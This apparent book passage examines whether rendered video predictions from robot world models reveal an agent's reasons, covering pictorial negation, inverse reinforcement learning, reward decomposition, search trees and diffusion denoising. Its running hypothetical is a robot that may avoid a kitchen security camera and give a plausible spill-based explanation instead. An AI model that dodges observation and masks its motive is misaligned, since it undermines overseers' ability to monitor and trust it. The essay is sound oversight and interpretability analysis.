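"Weakest" means that any other picture meeting the condition implies this one. Westerhoff's example is a gallery with pictures of a peach, a quince and a raspberry, one of each. The negation of the peach picture is the quince and the raspberry together, because adding the peach to them gives the whole gallery.

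The same operations can be applied to frames of the robot in the pantry, the hall and the kitchen instead of fruit. The negation of the kitchen frame is the pantry and hall frames together, which is not the same as the claim that the robot stays out of the kitchen. The disjunction of the hall and kitchen frames is whatever they share, perhaps the robot and its tray with no room around them. This picture doesn't rule out a trip across the terrace, as "the hall or the kitchen" does. A hypothetical is the missing piece that would complete a picture, so it doesn't show what would happen if the robot went through the kitchen.

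Westerhoff says that negative pictures need not depict what is not the case. He compares his negation to telling someone to ignore the men in the foreground of a painting and concentrate on the rest. His work shows that pictures can stand in logical relations to one another, but conveying an agent's reasons requires a way to express that one prediction counted against an option.

### Crosses, arrows and paired clips

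Road signs can forbid things without words. Giora and colleagues discuss signs for no entry and no right turn, and posters on which an artist has crossed out a face. They argue that viewers often keep the crossed-out thing in mind instead of replacing it with its opposite. A no-right-turn sign does not make drivers think "turn left", even where left is the only way to go. *Can pictures say no or not?* (2014) analyses a set of advertisements and concludes that pictures can express negation.

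Worth knew about red crossbars, but he counted them as linguistic rather than pictorial signs. Giora and colleagues largely agree, calling such markers "linguistic-like" because people perceive them as laid over the image and not as part of the scene. Much of the disagreement about whether pictures can express negation is therefore about what counts as part of the picture.

Greenberg offers a principled way to tell iconic signs from symbolic ones, using the example of a dial that shows how much water is in a tank. In one system, each 45 degrees of turn stands for another gallon, so 0 degrees means empty and 180 degrees means four gallons. Someone who can read the dial at 45 degrees can also read it at 90. In the other system, 90 degrees means empty, 180 means one gallon, 45 means two, 135 means three and 0 means four, so users have to memorize each position. The first system follows an iconic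 rule, which determines the content of every sign from its form in the same way. The second follows a symbolic rule, which pairs each sign with a content individually. Photographs are iconic, and words are symbolic.

Many signs combine symbolic and iconic elements. On a seating chart, the names are symbolic but their arrangement is iconic, because it matches the arrangement of the people in the room. Greenberg finds a symbolic element even in simple line drawings, where black stands for an edge and white for a surface.

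A kitchen frame with a red cross over it is another mixture, since the layout is iconic and the cross is symbolic. Giora and colleagues note that a cross had a positive meaning in the signs American hobos left for one another. An arrow on a floor plan can trace the robot's path iconically, while the arrowhead means "this way" by convention. Two clips side by side, one of the hall and one of the kitchen, are each iconic. But a viewer needs a convention to know that they show a chosen route and a rejected one, since the same arrangement could mean "before and after" or "two different robots".

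An overseer needs to know where the symbols come from. A world model trained on camera footage predicts what a camera would record, which doesn't include red crosses over rejected routes. An engineer would have to add the cross, ideally using the score that the planner gave the kitchen route. The cross would be only as reliable as its connection to that score, however realistic the kitchen looked. It also wouldn't show whether the robot avoided the kitchen because of the puddle or the camera. The engineer could invent more symbols, such as a droplet for slipping and an eye for being watched. With enough symbols, the display could express the robot's reasons, but it would then be partly a written language.

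Greenberg compares iconic representation to sailing, which is fast but limited to where the wind allows, and symbolic representation to kayaking, which is slower but can go anywhere. Adding symbols to a rendered future is a sensible way to get both speed and range, provided the overseer checks the picture and the symbols separately.

### What video adds

Video shows which way Wittgenstein's climber is moving, because a few frames later the man is either higher or lower. It also shows order and speed, and often what looks like cause and effect, as when a wheel meets the wet tiles, the robot skids, and the glasses fall.

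Viewers supply some of that causation themselves. Westerhoff describes a comic strip in which a hammer strikes a vase, the vase shatters, and a cat sleeping nearby wakes up. Each picture gives grounds for expecting the next but does not logically imply it, since a logical implication would still hold if pictures were added or reordered. If an extra picture shows that the vase was only on a television in the cat's room, the strip no longer gives the same grounds for expecting the cat to wake.

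A clip might show the robot reaching the kitchen door, stopping, turning and going down the hall. Most viewers would conclude that something in the kitchen made it turn. An extra frame of a guest waving from the hall would undermine that conclusion. Even if the viewers are right, the puddle and the camera in the kitchen may both have been in view when the robot stopped, in which case the clip doesn't show which one made it turn.

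Video comes closest to expressing a conditional. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts what will follow from a proposed action, so a decoded sequence of its predictions can express the second half of a sentence such as "If the robot goes through the kitchen, it will slip." The first half is in the action numbers given to the predictor, which don't appear in the images. A viewer without those numbers couldn't tell whether the clip showed something the robot was about to do, had ruled out or had done yesterday.

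"Probably" is similarly hard to show. In a single clip, the robot either skids or doesn't. Ten clips with seven skids would suggest a likelihood, but only to someone who knew they were samples of the same planned trip. Purpose is even harder to show, because a clip that ends with the drinks on the table is compatible with many goals.

Video answers some questions that a single frame leaves open, and accompanying information can answer some of the rest. An overseer who stores rendered clips should therefore store the proposed actions with them and note whether each clip is a forecast, a sample or an option under comparison. Without this information, even a perfect prediction may be impossible to interpret later.

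### What a frame settles and a sentence can skip

Pictures have an advantage that comes from the same source as their limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* illustrates it with an example adapted from Daniel Dennett. A written description of a tall woman in a hat can leave out whether she is wearing a watch. A photograph of her has to show either a watch or bare wrists unless something covers her wrists, in which case the viewer can see that the photograph leaves the question open.

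The robot's sentence about the wet floor could be honest and still leave out a child playing on the hall carpet. A sharp frame of the whole hall must show the child, an empty carpet or something that blocks the view. An overseer who would never have thought to ask about children will notice one in the picture. The same goes for the tilt of the tray, the gap between the robot's elbow and a vase, and the turned-up corner of a rug. The robot could describe any of these, but it would first have to select them, and a full description of one frame could run to many pages.

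This advantage has limits. Ned Block, Fodor and Michael Tye accuse Dennett of a "photographic fallacy", treating all pictures as photographs. A stick figure of a woman can leave open whether she is wearing a watch, even when nothing hides her wrists. Fodor adds that a blurry picture of a tiger may have no definite number of stripes. Similarly, a grey smear at the end of a rendered hall doesn't settle whether a child is there. A decoder must also colour every pixel, even where the latent state contains no information about that spot, so an empty carpet in the picture doesn't always mean that the robot expected the carpet to be empty.

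Subject to those cautions, the table compares a sharp frame of the robot halfway down the hall with a sentence the robot might have written instead: "I took the hall because I would probably have slipped on the wet kitchen floor and spilled the drinks."

| Information | Frame | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The route | Shown, if the viewer recognises the hall | Stated |
| The positions of the robot, tray and furniture | Shown | Left out |
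| A child on the hall carpet | Shown, unless something blocks the view | Left out |
| The absence of a camera in the hall | A viewer can infer it for the walls in view, along with countless other absences | Left out |
| The wet kitchen floor | Out of view | Stated |
| What would have happened in the kitchen | Not shown | Stated, with "probably" |
| What the robot wanted | Not shown | Implied |

A second frame, showing the kitchen, would fill some of the gaps in the middle column. It would show both the wet floor and the security camera, so the overseer still couldn't tell which of them mattered to the robot. The robot's sentence mentions the floor but not the camera. If the floor was the real reason, the overseer learns from the sentence what neither frame could show. But a robot that was avoiding the camera could have written the same sentence, and then the kitchen frame would be the only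 record of the camera.

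## Why one imagined future fits many goals

Better pictures would not show the overseer why the robot avoids the kitchen. Suppose the robot's world model is perfect and a decoder renders every prediction without error. Going through the hall takes 40 seconds, with a 2% risk of spilling the drinks and no camera. Going through the kitchen takes 30 seconds, but the wet floor raises the risk to 10% and the security camera is running.

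The robot's preferences are a separate matter. A spill-averse robot might lose 0.01 points for every second of the trip and 10 points for a spill. A camera-averse robot might lose the same 0.01 points per second and 1 point for being filmed, and not mind spills at all. Multiplying the cost of a spill by its probability gives each route an average score:

- Spill-averse robot, hall: −(40 × 0.01) − (0.02 × 10) = −0.6
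- Spill-averse robot, kitchen: −(30 × 0.01) − (0.10 × 10) = −1.3
- Camera-averse robot, hall: −(40 × 0.01) = −0.4
- Camera-averse robot, kitchen: −(30 × 0.01) − 1 = −1.3

Both robots take the hall. Their videos of the two routes would also be identical, including a spill in one kitchen trip out of ten, because the world model doesn't use the penalties to make its predictions.

Drying the kitchen floor does distinguish the two robots. If the risk of a spill there falls to 2%, the spill-averse robot scores the kitchen at −0.5 and switches to it, while the camera-averse robot still scores it at −1.3 and stays with the hall. But the spill-averse robot switches only when the risk drops below 3%, so an overseer who left it at 5% would see no change and might wrongly suspect that the robot was avoiding the camera.

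Rendered futures can rule out some explanations. A robot that cared only about speed would also take the hall if it wrongly expected the kitchen to take a minute, perhaps because it predicted a locked door. Its movements would look like those of the other two, but its rendered kitchen trip would show the locked door. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an agent might do in new conditions when observers are unsure of its world model. Rendered futures reduce that uncertainty, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the agent's preferences.

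### All the preferences that lead to the hall

The two robots are only two of many possibilities. Let w be the penalty for a spill and c the penalty for being filmed, and keep the cost of time at 0.01 points per second. The robot prefers the hall whenever

0.08w + c > 0.1

The 0.08 is the difference in spill risk between the routes, and the 0.1 is the penalty for the ten extra seconds. Infinitely many pairs of spill and camera penalties satisfy this condition. The spill-averse robot has w = 10 and c = 0, and the camera-averse robot has w = 0 and c = 1. A robot with a large spill penalty and a small camera penalty also satisfies it.

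Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to preferences, which it represents as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions that would make an observed policy the best available. They called the size of this set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key difficulty. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the set consists of the solutions to a list of linear inequalities like the one above. A reward of zero for everything is always in the set, because every policy then does equally well.

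Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Here that rule selects the camera explanation, because the hall wins by 0.9 points for the camera-averse robot and by 0.7 for the spill-averse robot. But raising the spill penalty from 10 to 20 widens the second margin to 1.5, and the rule then selects the spill explanation. Such a rule can be useful for teaching a machine to copy a skilled driver, where any reward function that produces good driving will do, but its result isn't evidence about whether the robot was avoiding the camera.

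Changing an agent's situation provides evidence about its goals. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y when this doesn't lengthen its route. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In their illustration, an agent with both rewards goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four.

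Drying the floor works the same way. If the robot still takes the hall afterwards, c must be greater than 0.1. If it still takes the hall when someone covers the camera but leaves the floor wet, w must be greater than 1.25. Like the bomber Louis, a robot that takes the hall in both tests has two sufficient reasons. An overseer who uses the inequalities will not conclude from its unchanged choice that it doesn't care about the wet floor or the camera.

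Amin and Singh show that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can work out how much an agent values each state from surprisingly few experiments. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between a given state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, then adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The unit of measurement and a constant added to every value remain unknown, but neither affects behaviour. Estimates from a single environment are much worse. In simulated mazes where the best square was worth 10 points, even the best estimate from one maze was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square.

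These results assume an agent that always acts optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a similar result for agents whose choices are partly random in a specified way. Observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. The overseer may not need to determine the rewards fully, since *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that data from suitably varied environments can support predictions in a new one without doing so. An overseer who can run the robot in several different kitchens should therefore learn more about its goals than one who studies a single rendered trip in more and more detail.

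### What an exact score leaves open

Suppose the overseer can read the robot's scores for both routes as well as watch the videos. The hall's score would then distinguish the two robots above, since it is −0.6 for the spill-averse robot and −0.4 for the camera-averse one. But if the camera-averse robot also dislikes the hall carpet, and this lowers its score for the hall by 0.2 points, the two robots score both routes identically, even though only the spill-averse robot will switch when the floor dries.

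The scores can match because a 10% chance of losing 10 points and a certain loss of 1 point have the same average. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. It works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under various kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data. One kind is the Q-function, which gives the expected total reward for taking each action in each state. Even a complete and exact Q-function can't distinguish between reward functions that assign different rewards to an action's possible results but have the same average.

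This matters when conditions change. Skalse and colleagues show that if the probabilities of what follows an action change, as they might when a floor is dried, a reward function inferred from the old Q-function can imply any score for that action. This result holds only if rewards can depend on what follows the action, as a penalty for spilling does.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Imagine that the robot gains 5 points on entering the hall and loses 5 on leaving it. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the total for the trip is the same as before. In general, a reward function R can be replaced by

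R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the discount and Φ any function that assigns a number to each state (zero to states that end the task). This change, known as potential shaping, never alters which policies are best, in any environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit for inference from expert behaviour: however rich the data, they cannot detect shaping. An overseer who wants to predict what the robot will do has no need to.

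Scores for individual trips are far more informative than averages. On a kitchen trip where nothing spills, the spill-averse robot gives a score of −0.3 and the camera-averse robot gives −1.3. If the drinks spill, the scores are −10.3 and −1.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that exact scores for every possible trip determine the reward function up to shaping, apart from rewards for events that can never happen. So an engineer whose agent scores sampled rollouts should store each score with its clip instead of keeping only the average. An overseer who saw a bad score on a clip of a safe, dry crossing would then have reason to look for a cause other than spills.

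### Scores in real robots

A person gives V-JEPA 2-AC its goal as an image, so the overseer knows which image the agent is trying to match. But an image of glasses on the dining table also shows the chairs, the tablecloth and the light from the window, and the score adds up differences across the whole latent state. A prediction with the glasses slightly out of place could score the same as one with the glasses in the right place and a chair moved. The overseer learns from the score how close each prediction is to the goal image, but not how the two differ.

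The encoder also limits what can affect the score. Assran and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2-AC's abilities depend on the information its latent states capture. If the encoder discards a thin film of water on a floor, two futures that differ only in the water will get the same score, even if the person who chose the goal image cared whether the floor was wet.

The planner in *Cosmos Policy* (2026) uses a different kind of score. It compares candidate actions by their value, the total reward the policy expects from the predicted future state onwards.

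A value of this kind is the policy's estimate of how good the predicted result is, which the predicted images don't show. It doesn't reveal which features of the result led to that estimate. A low value for the kitchen could come from the puddle, the camera or a poor memory of similar rooms. The policy also learned from human demonstrations, so it could have copied a habit of avoiding kitchens. If it therefore proposed only hall routes, the planner would never compute a value for the kitchen.

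### Splitting the reward into named parts

Designers can avoid some of this ambiguity by dividing the reward into named parts before training, a technique called reward decomposition. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Van Seijen and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2017 to make learning more efficient. In a game like Pac-Man, one part of the reward might be for staying alive and another for reaching goals. The agent learns a separate expected total for each part, and the sum of these totals guides its choice of action. For the original two robots, the parts would look like this:

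| Part of the score | Spill-averse, hall | Spill-averse, kitchen | Camera-averse, hall | Camera-averse, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Spills | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.4 | −1.3 |

The two kitchen columns show different reasons for the same total. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) presents such numbers as bars, one for each part of each action's score. Researchers have also tested this display on users. The agents described in the paper choose the action with the highest total, so the bars show the quantities that produced the choice. A decoded video of a latent state is not guaranteed to show what produced the agent's choice.

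*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers two ways of turning the parts into an explanation. A reward difference explanation subtracts one action's parts from another's. For the spill-averse robot, the hall is 0.1 points worse on time and 0.8 better on spills. A minimal sufficient explanation is shorter, listing only enough advantages to outweigh the disadvantages, but it can mislead. A robot with both aversions gains 0.8 points on spills and 1.0 on the camera by taking the hall, and either gain alone outweighs the lost time. The shorter explanation would include only one of these gains, so the overseer might expect the robot to change its route if that gain disappeared.

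The bigger weakness is that the designers choose how to split the reward into parts. If they define a single part called "safety" that includes a penalty for being filmed, the overseer will see a large safety penalty in the kitchen and naturally attribute it to the puddle. The method also needs a reward to split, and a policy that learned only by copying demonstrations may never have had one.

### When the agent may be choosing badly

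So far, we have assumed that the robot always takes the route it scores higher. Without that assumption, behaviour reveals even less about goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner that turns preferences into actions. They point out that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

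For example, a robot might gain a point for being filmed and 0.01 points for every second it takes, but have a planner that always picks the lowest-scoring option. It would score the hall at 0.4 and the kitchen at 1.3, and take the hall. This robot behaves exactly like the camera-averse one, including when someone dries the floor or covers the camera, so such experiments cannot distinguish the two.

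Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse robot. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces its reward function and planner. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse robot is about as simple as the sensible one. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the robot is rewarded for whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complex than these, though they offer a conjecture with supporting arguments, not a proof.

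People get around the problem with assumptions they rarely notice. When they see a waiter walk around a puddle, they assume he is trying not to slip, not that he wants to fall and keeps failing. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't be learned from observation alone.

They studied human preferences, but an engineer can sometimes learn more about a robot's. V-JEPA 2-AC's developers wrote its planner, so they know it minimizes the distance to the goal rather than maximizing it. When a single network produces the actions directly, there may be no separate planner to inspect. If such a robot does a task badly, its overseer has to consider that the bad result was its goal, that it had a different goal but lacked the skill to reach it, or that it had no preference about the outcome.

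### Correct predictions of failed tasks

A study of robot failures in *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov et al., 2026) shows what rendered futures contribute in such cases. Sidorov and colleagues built a world action model and adapted it to RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model predicts about one second of video together with 16 steps of movement, and the robot carries out all 16 steps before the model looks again and makes a new prediction. The researchers compared each predicted view from the head camera with what the camera recorded afterwards.

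They did this in clean scenes like those in the training demonstrations, and in altered scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. They then reviewed 20 random failures from each setting. In 19 of the 20 clean failures, the policy had correctly predicted what happened, including the bad result. In their words, the policy "foresees what its actions do and still chooses the wrong ones." It predicted blocks stacked in the wrong order, an object dropped beside its target, and a block that the gripper never released.

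In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from how the policy perceived the scene. In some, its predicted video departed from what happened, and in others it grasped the wrong object and correctly predicted doing so. With only 20 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, but the contrast with the clean scenes is large. DreamZero's developers had attributed most of its failures to its video generation. Sidorov and colleagues conclude that this holds in unfamiliar scenes but not in familiar ones.

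The clean failures are good evidence that the policy expected the wrong order in the last moments of the task, because the predicted video shows the wrong block on top. An overseer who saw only the badly stacked blocks couldn't rule out that the policy had expected the right order and something had slipped. But the review doesn't establish that the policy foresaw the wrong order when it picked up the first block. Each prediction covers about a second, so by the time the video shows the wrong block on top, the arm may already be holding it there.

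An overseer can learn even less from it about what the policy was aiming at. The policy might have misread the instruction and aimed at the wrong order, or it might have lacked the skill to correct a mistake. "Chooses" may also be too strong a word. The policy learned from demonstrations to produce video and movements together. No step in its training scores a predicted result against the instruction, so a correct forecast of a bad result would give it no reason to stop.

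Sidorov and colleagues also found that the policy succeeded more often when its predictions were accurate, mostly in altered scenes. In those scenes, it succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27% of those with the least accurate. In clean scenes, its success rate stayed between 86% and 96% except in the 6% of episodes with the largest prediction errors. Because failing could itself make a scene harder to predict, they also judged the altered-scene predictions by the first 100 steps alone. The policy still succeeded twice as often in episodes with accurate early predictions as in those with poor ones. But a confusing background could spoil both the video and the movements without either affecting the other. To tell whether the video affects the movements, researchers would have to change the video itself.

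An overseer can use these forecasts without knowing the policy's reasons. A monitoring program could compare each predicted second with the instruction and stop the arm before the wrong block lands. The program would need its own information about the correct order, because the policy would produce the same video whether it had misread the instruction, lacked the skill to follow it or had no preference about the order.

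## Evidence about the alternatives an agent rejected

Someone who asks why the tray-carrying robot didn't go through the kitchen is assuming that its computation included a kitchen route. In some robots it did, because a planner predicted the kitchen trip, scored it and chose the hall instead. Other robots produce only one route, so an overseer who looks for a rejected one will find nothing, or only something that resembles one.

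### Choosing a future or only sampling one

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) compares three kinds of policy. A direct imitator maps its observations directly to an action. An imitated world action model predicts a future like those in its demonstrations, then infers the action that goes with it. A world-model policy predicts and scores the result of each of several candidate actions, then picks one.

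An imitated world action model looks like a planner because it predicts a future before it acts. Yu proves that, under ideal conditions, it behaves exactly like the direct imitator. The core of the proof is the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities:

Σ p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

Here h is what the robot has observed so far, y is a future, a is an action, and the sum runs over all possible futures. Suppose people carrying trays in situations like this one took the hall 80% of the time and the kitchen 20% of the time. The model then generates a hall video in 80% of runs and works out the movements for it. Its probability of taking the hall is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as the direct imitator's. When it generates a hall video, it has sampled the more likely route without finding anything wrong with the kitchen.

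An overseer could rerun the model until it produced a kitchen video. The video would be evidence that the demonstrators sometimes used the kitchen, but not that the robot had considered the kitchen and decided against it.

Yu's proof assumes unlimited demonstrations, perfect training and a model that samples faithfully from the futures it has learned. Real models don't meet these assumptions, and predicting video may well help them learn from limited data. But the result still shows that when an agent predicts a future before acting, this is not evidence that it compared that future with others.

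An engineer can turn some of these models into planners by fixing a candidate action, generating the future that follows and scoring it. Even if the planner does choose by comparing these futures, its predictions can be wrong, including those for the actions it rejects. For example, demonstrators might cross the wet kitchen only when they can feel that their shoes grip well, which the camera doesn't record. The demonstrations would then contain only safe crossings, and a model that fitted them perfectly would predict a safe crossing even for a robot with smooth wheels. Yu constructs a family of environments with two actions in which no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid a loss in the worst case, but a single informative trial of an action removes the loss.

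### What a search tree records

MuZero's tree search leaves the most direct record of a comparison. Suppose a planner of this type ran 100 simulations for the tray-carrying robot and produced these (invented) results:

| Moves | Visits | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 70 | −0.60 |
| Hall, then straight on | 57 | −0.58 |
| Hall, then around the rug | 12 | −0.69 |
| Kitchen | 24 | −1.30 |
| Kitchen, then straight across | 15 | −1.34 |
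| Kitchen, then along the wall | 8 | −1.22 |
| Wait in the pantry | 6 | −1.50 |

(The continuations add up to one visit fewer than the move before them because the first visit to a move only adds it to the tree.)

If the planner takes the most visited first move, these counts determined its choice. The overseer can see that the kitchen was an option, that the planner tried two ways across it, and that even the better one scored well below the hall, none of which appears in the finished trip or a video of the hall.

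The tree doesn't show why the spill-averse robot and the camera-averse robot each scored the kitchen at −1.30. Decoded images of the kitchen branches might help, but MuZero's hidden states may not contain enough information to produce them. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) describes a version of MuZero whose world model was also trained to predict the game screen, including features that had no effect on the reward. The paper reports that this did not harm the agent's play. With a world model like that, an overseer could check whether the low-scoring kitchen branches end in a spill.

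A low visit count can have more than one cause. Waiting in the pantry may have received only six visits because it scored badly in simulation or because the policy network rated it poorly before the search began. An average over six simulations is also less reliable than one over 70.

The tree contains no route across the terrace. The terrace door may have been locked, or the network may have given the terrace such a low probability that the search never tried it. An overseer might care more about a missing option like this than about any branch in the tree, especially if the option was to ask a person for help. Storing the network's initial probabilities with the tree would show which available moves the search had neglected.

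A planner can reject many candidates without considering the alternatives an overseer wants to know about. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner discards 790 of its 800 candidate movements in every round. Each candidate is a small shift of the gripper, so a complete log would show why the gripper moved slightly left instead of slightly right, but not why the arm reached for the cup instead of the plate. The person who supplied the goal image had already chosen the cup.

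### Predicting an action without explaining it

One way to check whether a plan is related to an agent's behaviour is to see whether it helps predict the agent's next actions. Chung and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five moves and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

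The network was right about MuZero 40% of the time when given only the current screen and move, and 87% of the time when also given the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. Its accuracy improved about as much with the plans of Thinker, an agent that learns how to use its world model. DRC and IMPALA have no explicit plans, so the researchers supplied their internal activations instead, which helped only moderately.

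The increase from 40% to 87% is strong evidence that MuZero's plans are connected to its later moves. The plans don't fix those moves, because MuZero searches again at every step and can choose a different move. But the network received only the line of play MuZero ranked highest, so an overseer can't learn anything from this result about the rejected lines.

A second experiment shows that a simulated future can help predict an agent's behavior without explaining it. DRC and IMPALA choose their moves without a world model. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside each agent, ran the agent inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predicting network. These simulated futures, which the agents never used, led to better predictions than the plans that MuZero and Thinker did use. Sokoban has simple rules, so the simulated game was almost the same as the real one, and the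 agents behaved almost the same way in it.

Similarly, a colleague who has seen a waiter take the hall every evening can predict that he will take it again without knowing whether he is avoiding the puddle or the chef. To learn the robot's reasons, an overseer needs a record that influenced the choice.

Plans had a practical advantage when the world model was poor. Chung and colleagues made the model much smaller, made a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random, or displayed the agent's character slightly away from its true position. Under these changes, predictions of the agent's moves generally lost less accuracy when based on plans than when based on simulation. The researchers' explanation is that a search can still produce a usable plan if it predicts values and rewards well, even when it gets the screen wrong. A simulated agent has to react to the faulty screens, which may look like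 nothing it met in training. A plan can therefore help predict an agent's next moves even when its pictures of the future are inaccurate. Neither source was consistently better at predicting whether the agent would step on a particular tile.

### Alternatives that appear during denoising

Options that a video model rejected may show up in its denoising steps, even though the model doesn't build a search tree. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* that several solutions are present in the early steps and that all but one disappear before the video is finished.

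The unfinished video is too noisy to show this directly. At each step, Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the finished video that the model was currently predicting:

x̂₀ = xₛ − σₛ v(xₛ, s, c)

Here xₛ is the noisy latent state of the whole video at step s, σₛ is the noise level, c is the prompt and first image, and v is the network's prediction of the direction from the clean video to the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean video, which the decoder turns into images.

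In one maze, the early estimates showed a robot taking the upper and lower routes at the same time. The upper route then faded as the lower one became clearer. In another example, a plant moved towards four shelves at once before ending up on one. When the task was to rotate an object, the early images showed it at many angles, one on top of another. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found such alternatives in 72% of them. Most of the rest were simpler tasks in which the model went directly to a solution.

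This would be valuable evidence if the model had compared the two routes and rejected one. But there is a simpler explanation. A denoising network that learns by minimising squared error should output the average of all the clean videos that could lie behind its noisy input, weighted by how probable each one is. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the weights for a set of training images. For two equally common videos, one of the hall and one of the kitchen, each weight is proportional to

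exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2η)

where x is the noisy input, y is the clean video and η is the amount of noise. Suppose the input is slightly closer to the hall video, so that the two squared distances differ by 2. With η at 10, the average is 52% hall and 48% kitchen, and both routes would appear as faint ghosts. With η at 1 it is 73% hall, and with η at 0.2 it is 99% hall. (In a real run the distances change too, but the pattern is similar.) The kitchen fades away although nothing has evaluated it. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) describes the same transition and notes that, at high noise, a state contains almost no information about where it will end up.

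Wang and colleagues considered the objection that they were only seeing uncertainty. They replied that ordinary blur lacks clear structure, whereas these candidates are coherent and suit the task. They also found more such candidates in a model with extra training on visual reasoning than in general video models. Neither point settles the matter, because an average of two sensible routes would also contain two sensible routes, and a model trained on mazes would naturally spread its probability over valid paths.

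They also replaced the entire video with random noise at a single step, which cut the model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less damage. They conclude that the reasoning unfolds over the denoising steps rather than from one frame to the next. The comparison is uneven, though, because noise in a single frame leaves the neighbouring frames intact, and the model can use them to repair the damage. The experiment is good evidence that the steps matter to the result, but it doesn't show that the model weighed one route against another.

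Chance may decide which route a video model shows. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, studied mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without falling into a lake. In 163 small mazes, the pattern of movement in the predicted video after five of the 40 denoising steps was already 93% similar to the pattern in the finished one. They then added fresh noise partway through and let the model finish again. On their measure, the new routes differed from the old ones by at most 25%, whereas routes generated from different initial noise differed by 68%. They conclude that the initial noise largely determines the route.

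If so, the model's training determines which routes are likely, and the random start mostly determines which of them appears. There might then be no better explanation for why the robot chose the hall rather than the kitchen than the random number that started the run. An overseer would find this useful to know, since a robot that avoids a camera by chance in one run will probably not keep avoiding it.

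The studies disagree about how firmly the early steps fix the solution. Wang and colleagues found that noise did the most damage around steps 20 to 30, and they describe examples in which a right solution replaced a wrong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, found little self-correction across a broader set of tasks and report that later steps mostly refine the early solution.

*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026), which shares some authors with the first study, applies the same decoding method to a newer video model and to a model that generates images and text. It shows examples of both models producing several candidate paths before one remains. It also compares a video model's answers to a colour-sequence puzzle before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model settled on blue, which was wrong, within the first few steps. After training, it began with purple,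 changed its answer at step 6 and finished with pink, which was correct. Training may therefore affect how long a solution stays open to change, but this is one example, and the paper doesn't report how often it happens.

If an early estimate shows both routes, an engineer can learn more by saving that state and finishing the video from it 20 times, with fresh noise each time. If all 20 videos show the hall, the kitchen was already very unlikely at that point, even though it was still visible in the estimate. If the videos are split, the engineer can change the first image so that the floor is dry and see whether the kitchen becomes more common. This would test whether the puddle affected the outcome, which an engineer can't do by watching a route fade from the estimates. The method requires saving the random seed and the early states, because the finished video contains neither.

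Newman and colleagues also show how to turn sampling into a real choice. Their method runs many random starts for only a few steps, decodes the early estimates and has a separate program score them. The program is given the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes, and it rewards progress towards the gift and penalises time spent in the lakes. With the computation needed to finish ten videos, the method can examine 73 early estimates and finish the highest-scoring one. In the smallest mazes, when the method finished its two highest-scoring candidates, at least one succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation.

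Each discarded route now has a score, and the score is why the system discarded it. Anyone who can read the scoring formula can explain the selection exactly, but not why the video model proposed those routes. Other selection methods give less evidence of why an alternative was rejected. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) generates several videos and combines their answers into a consensus. An answer may lose this vote just because it appeared in too few videos, even if nothing found a fault in it.

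### Futures made for the explanation

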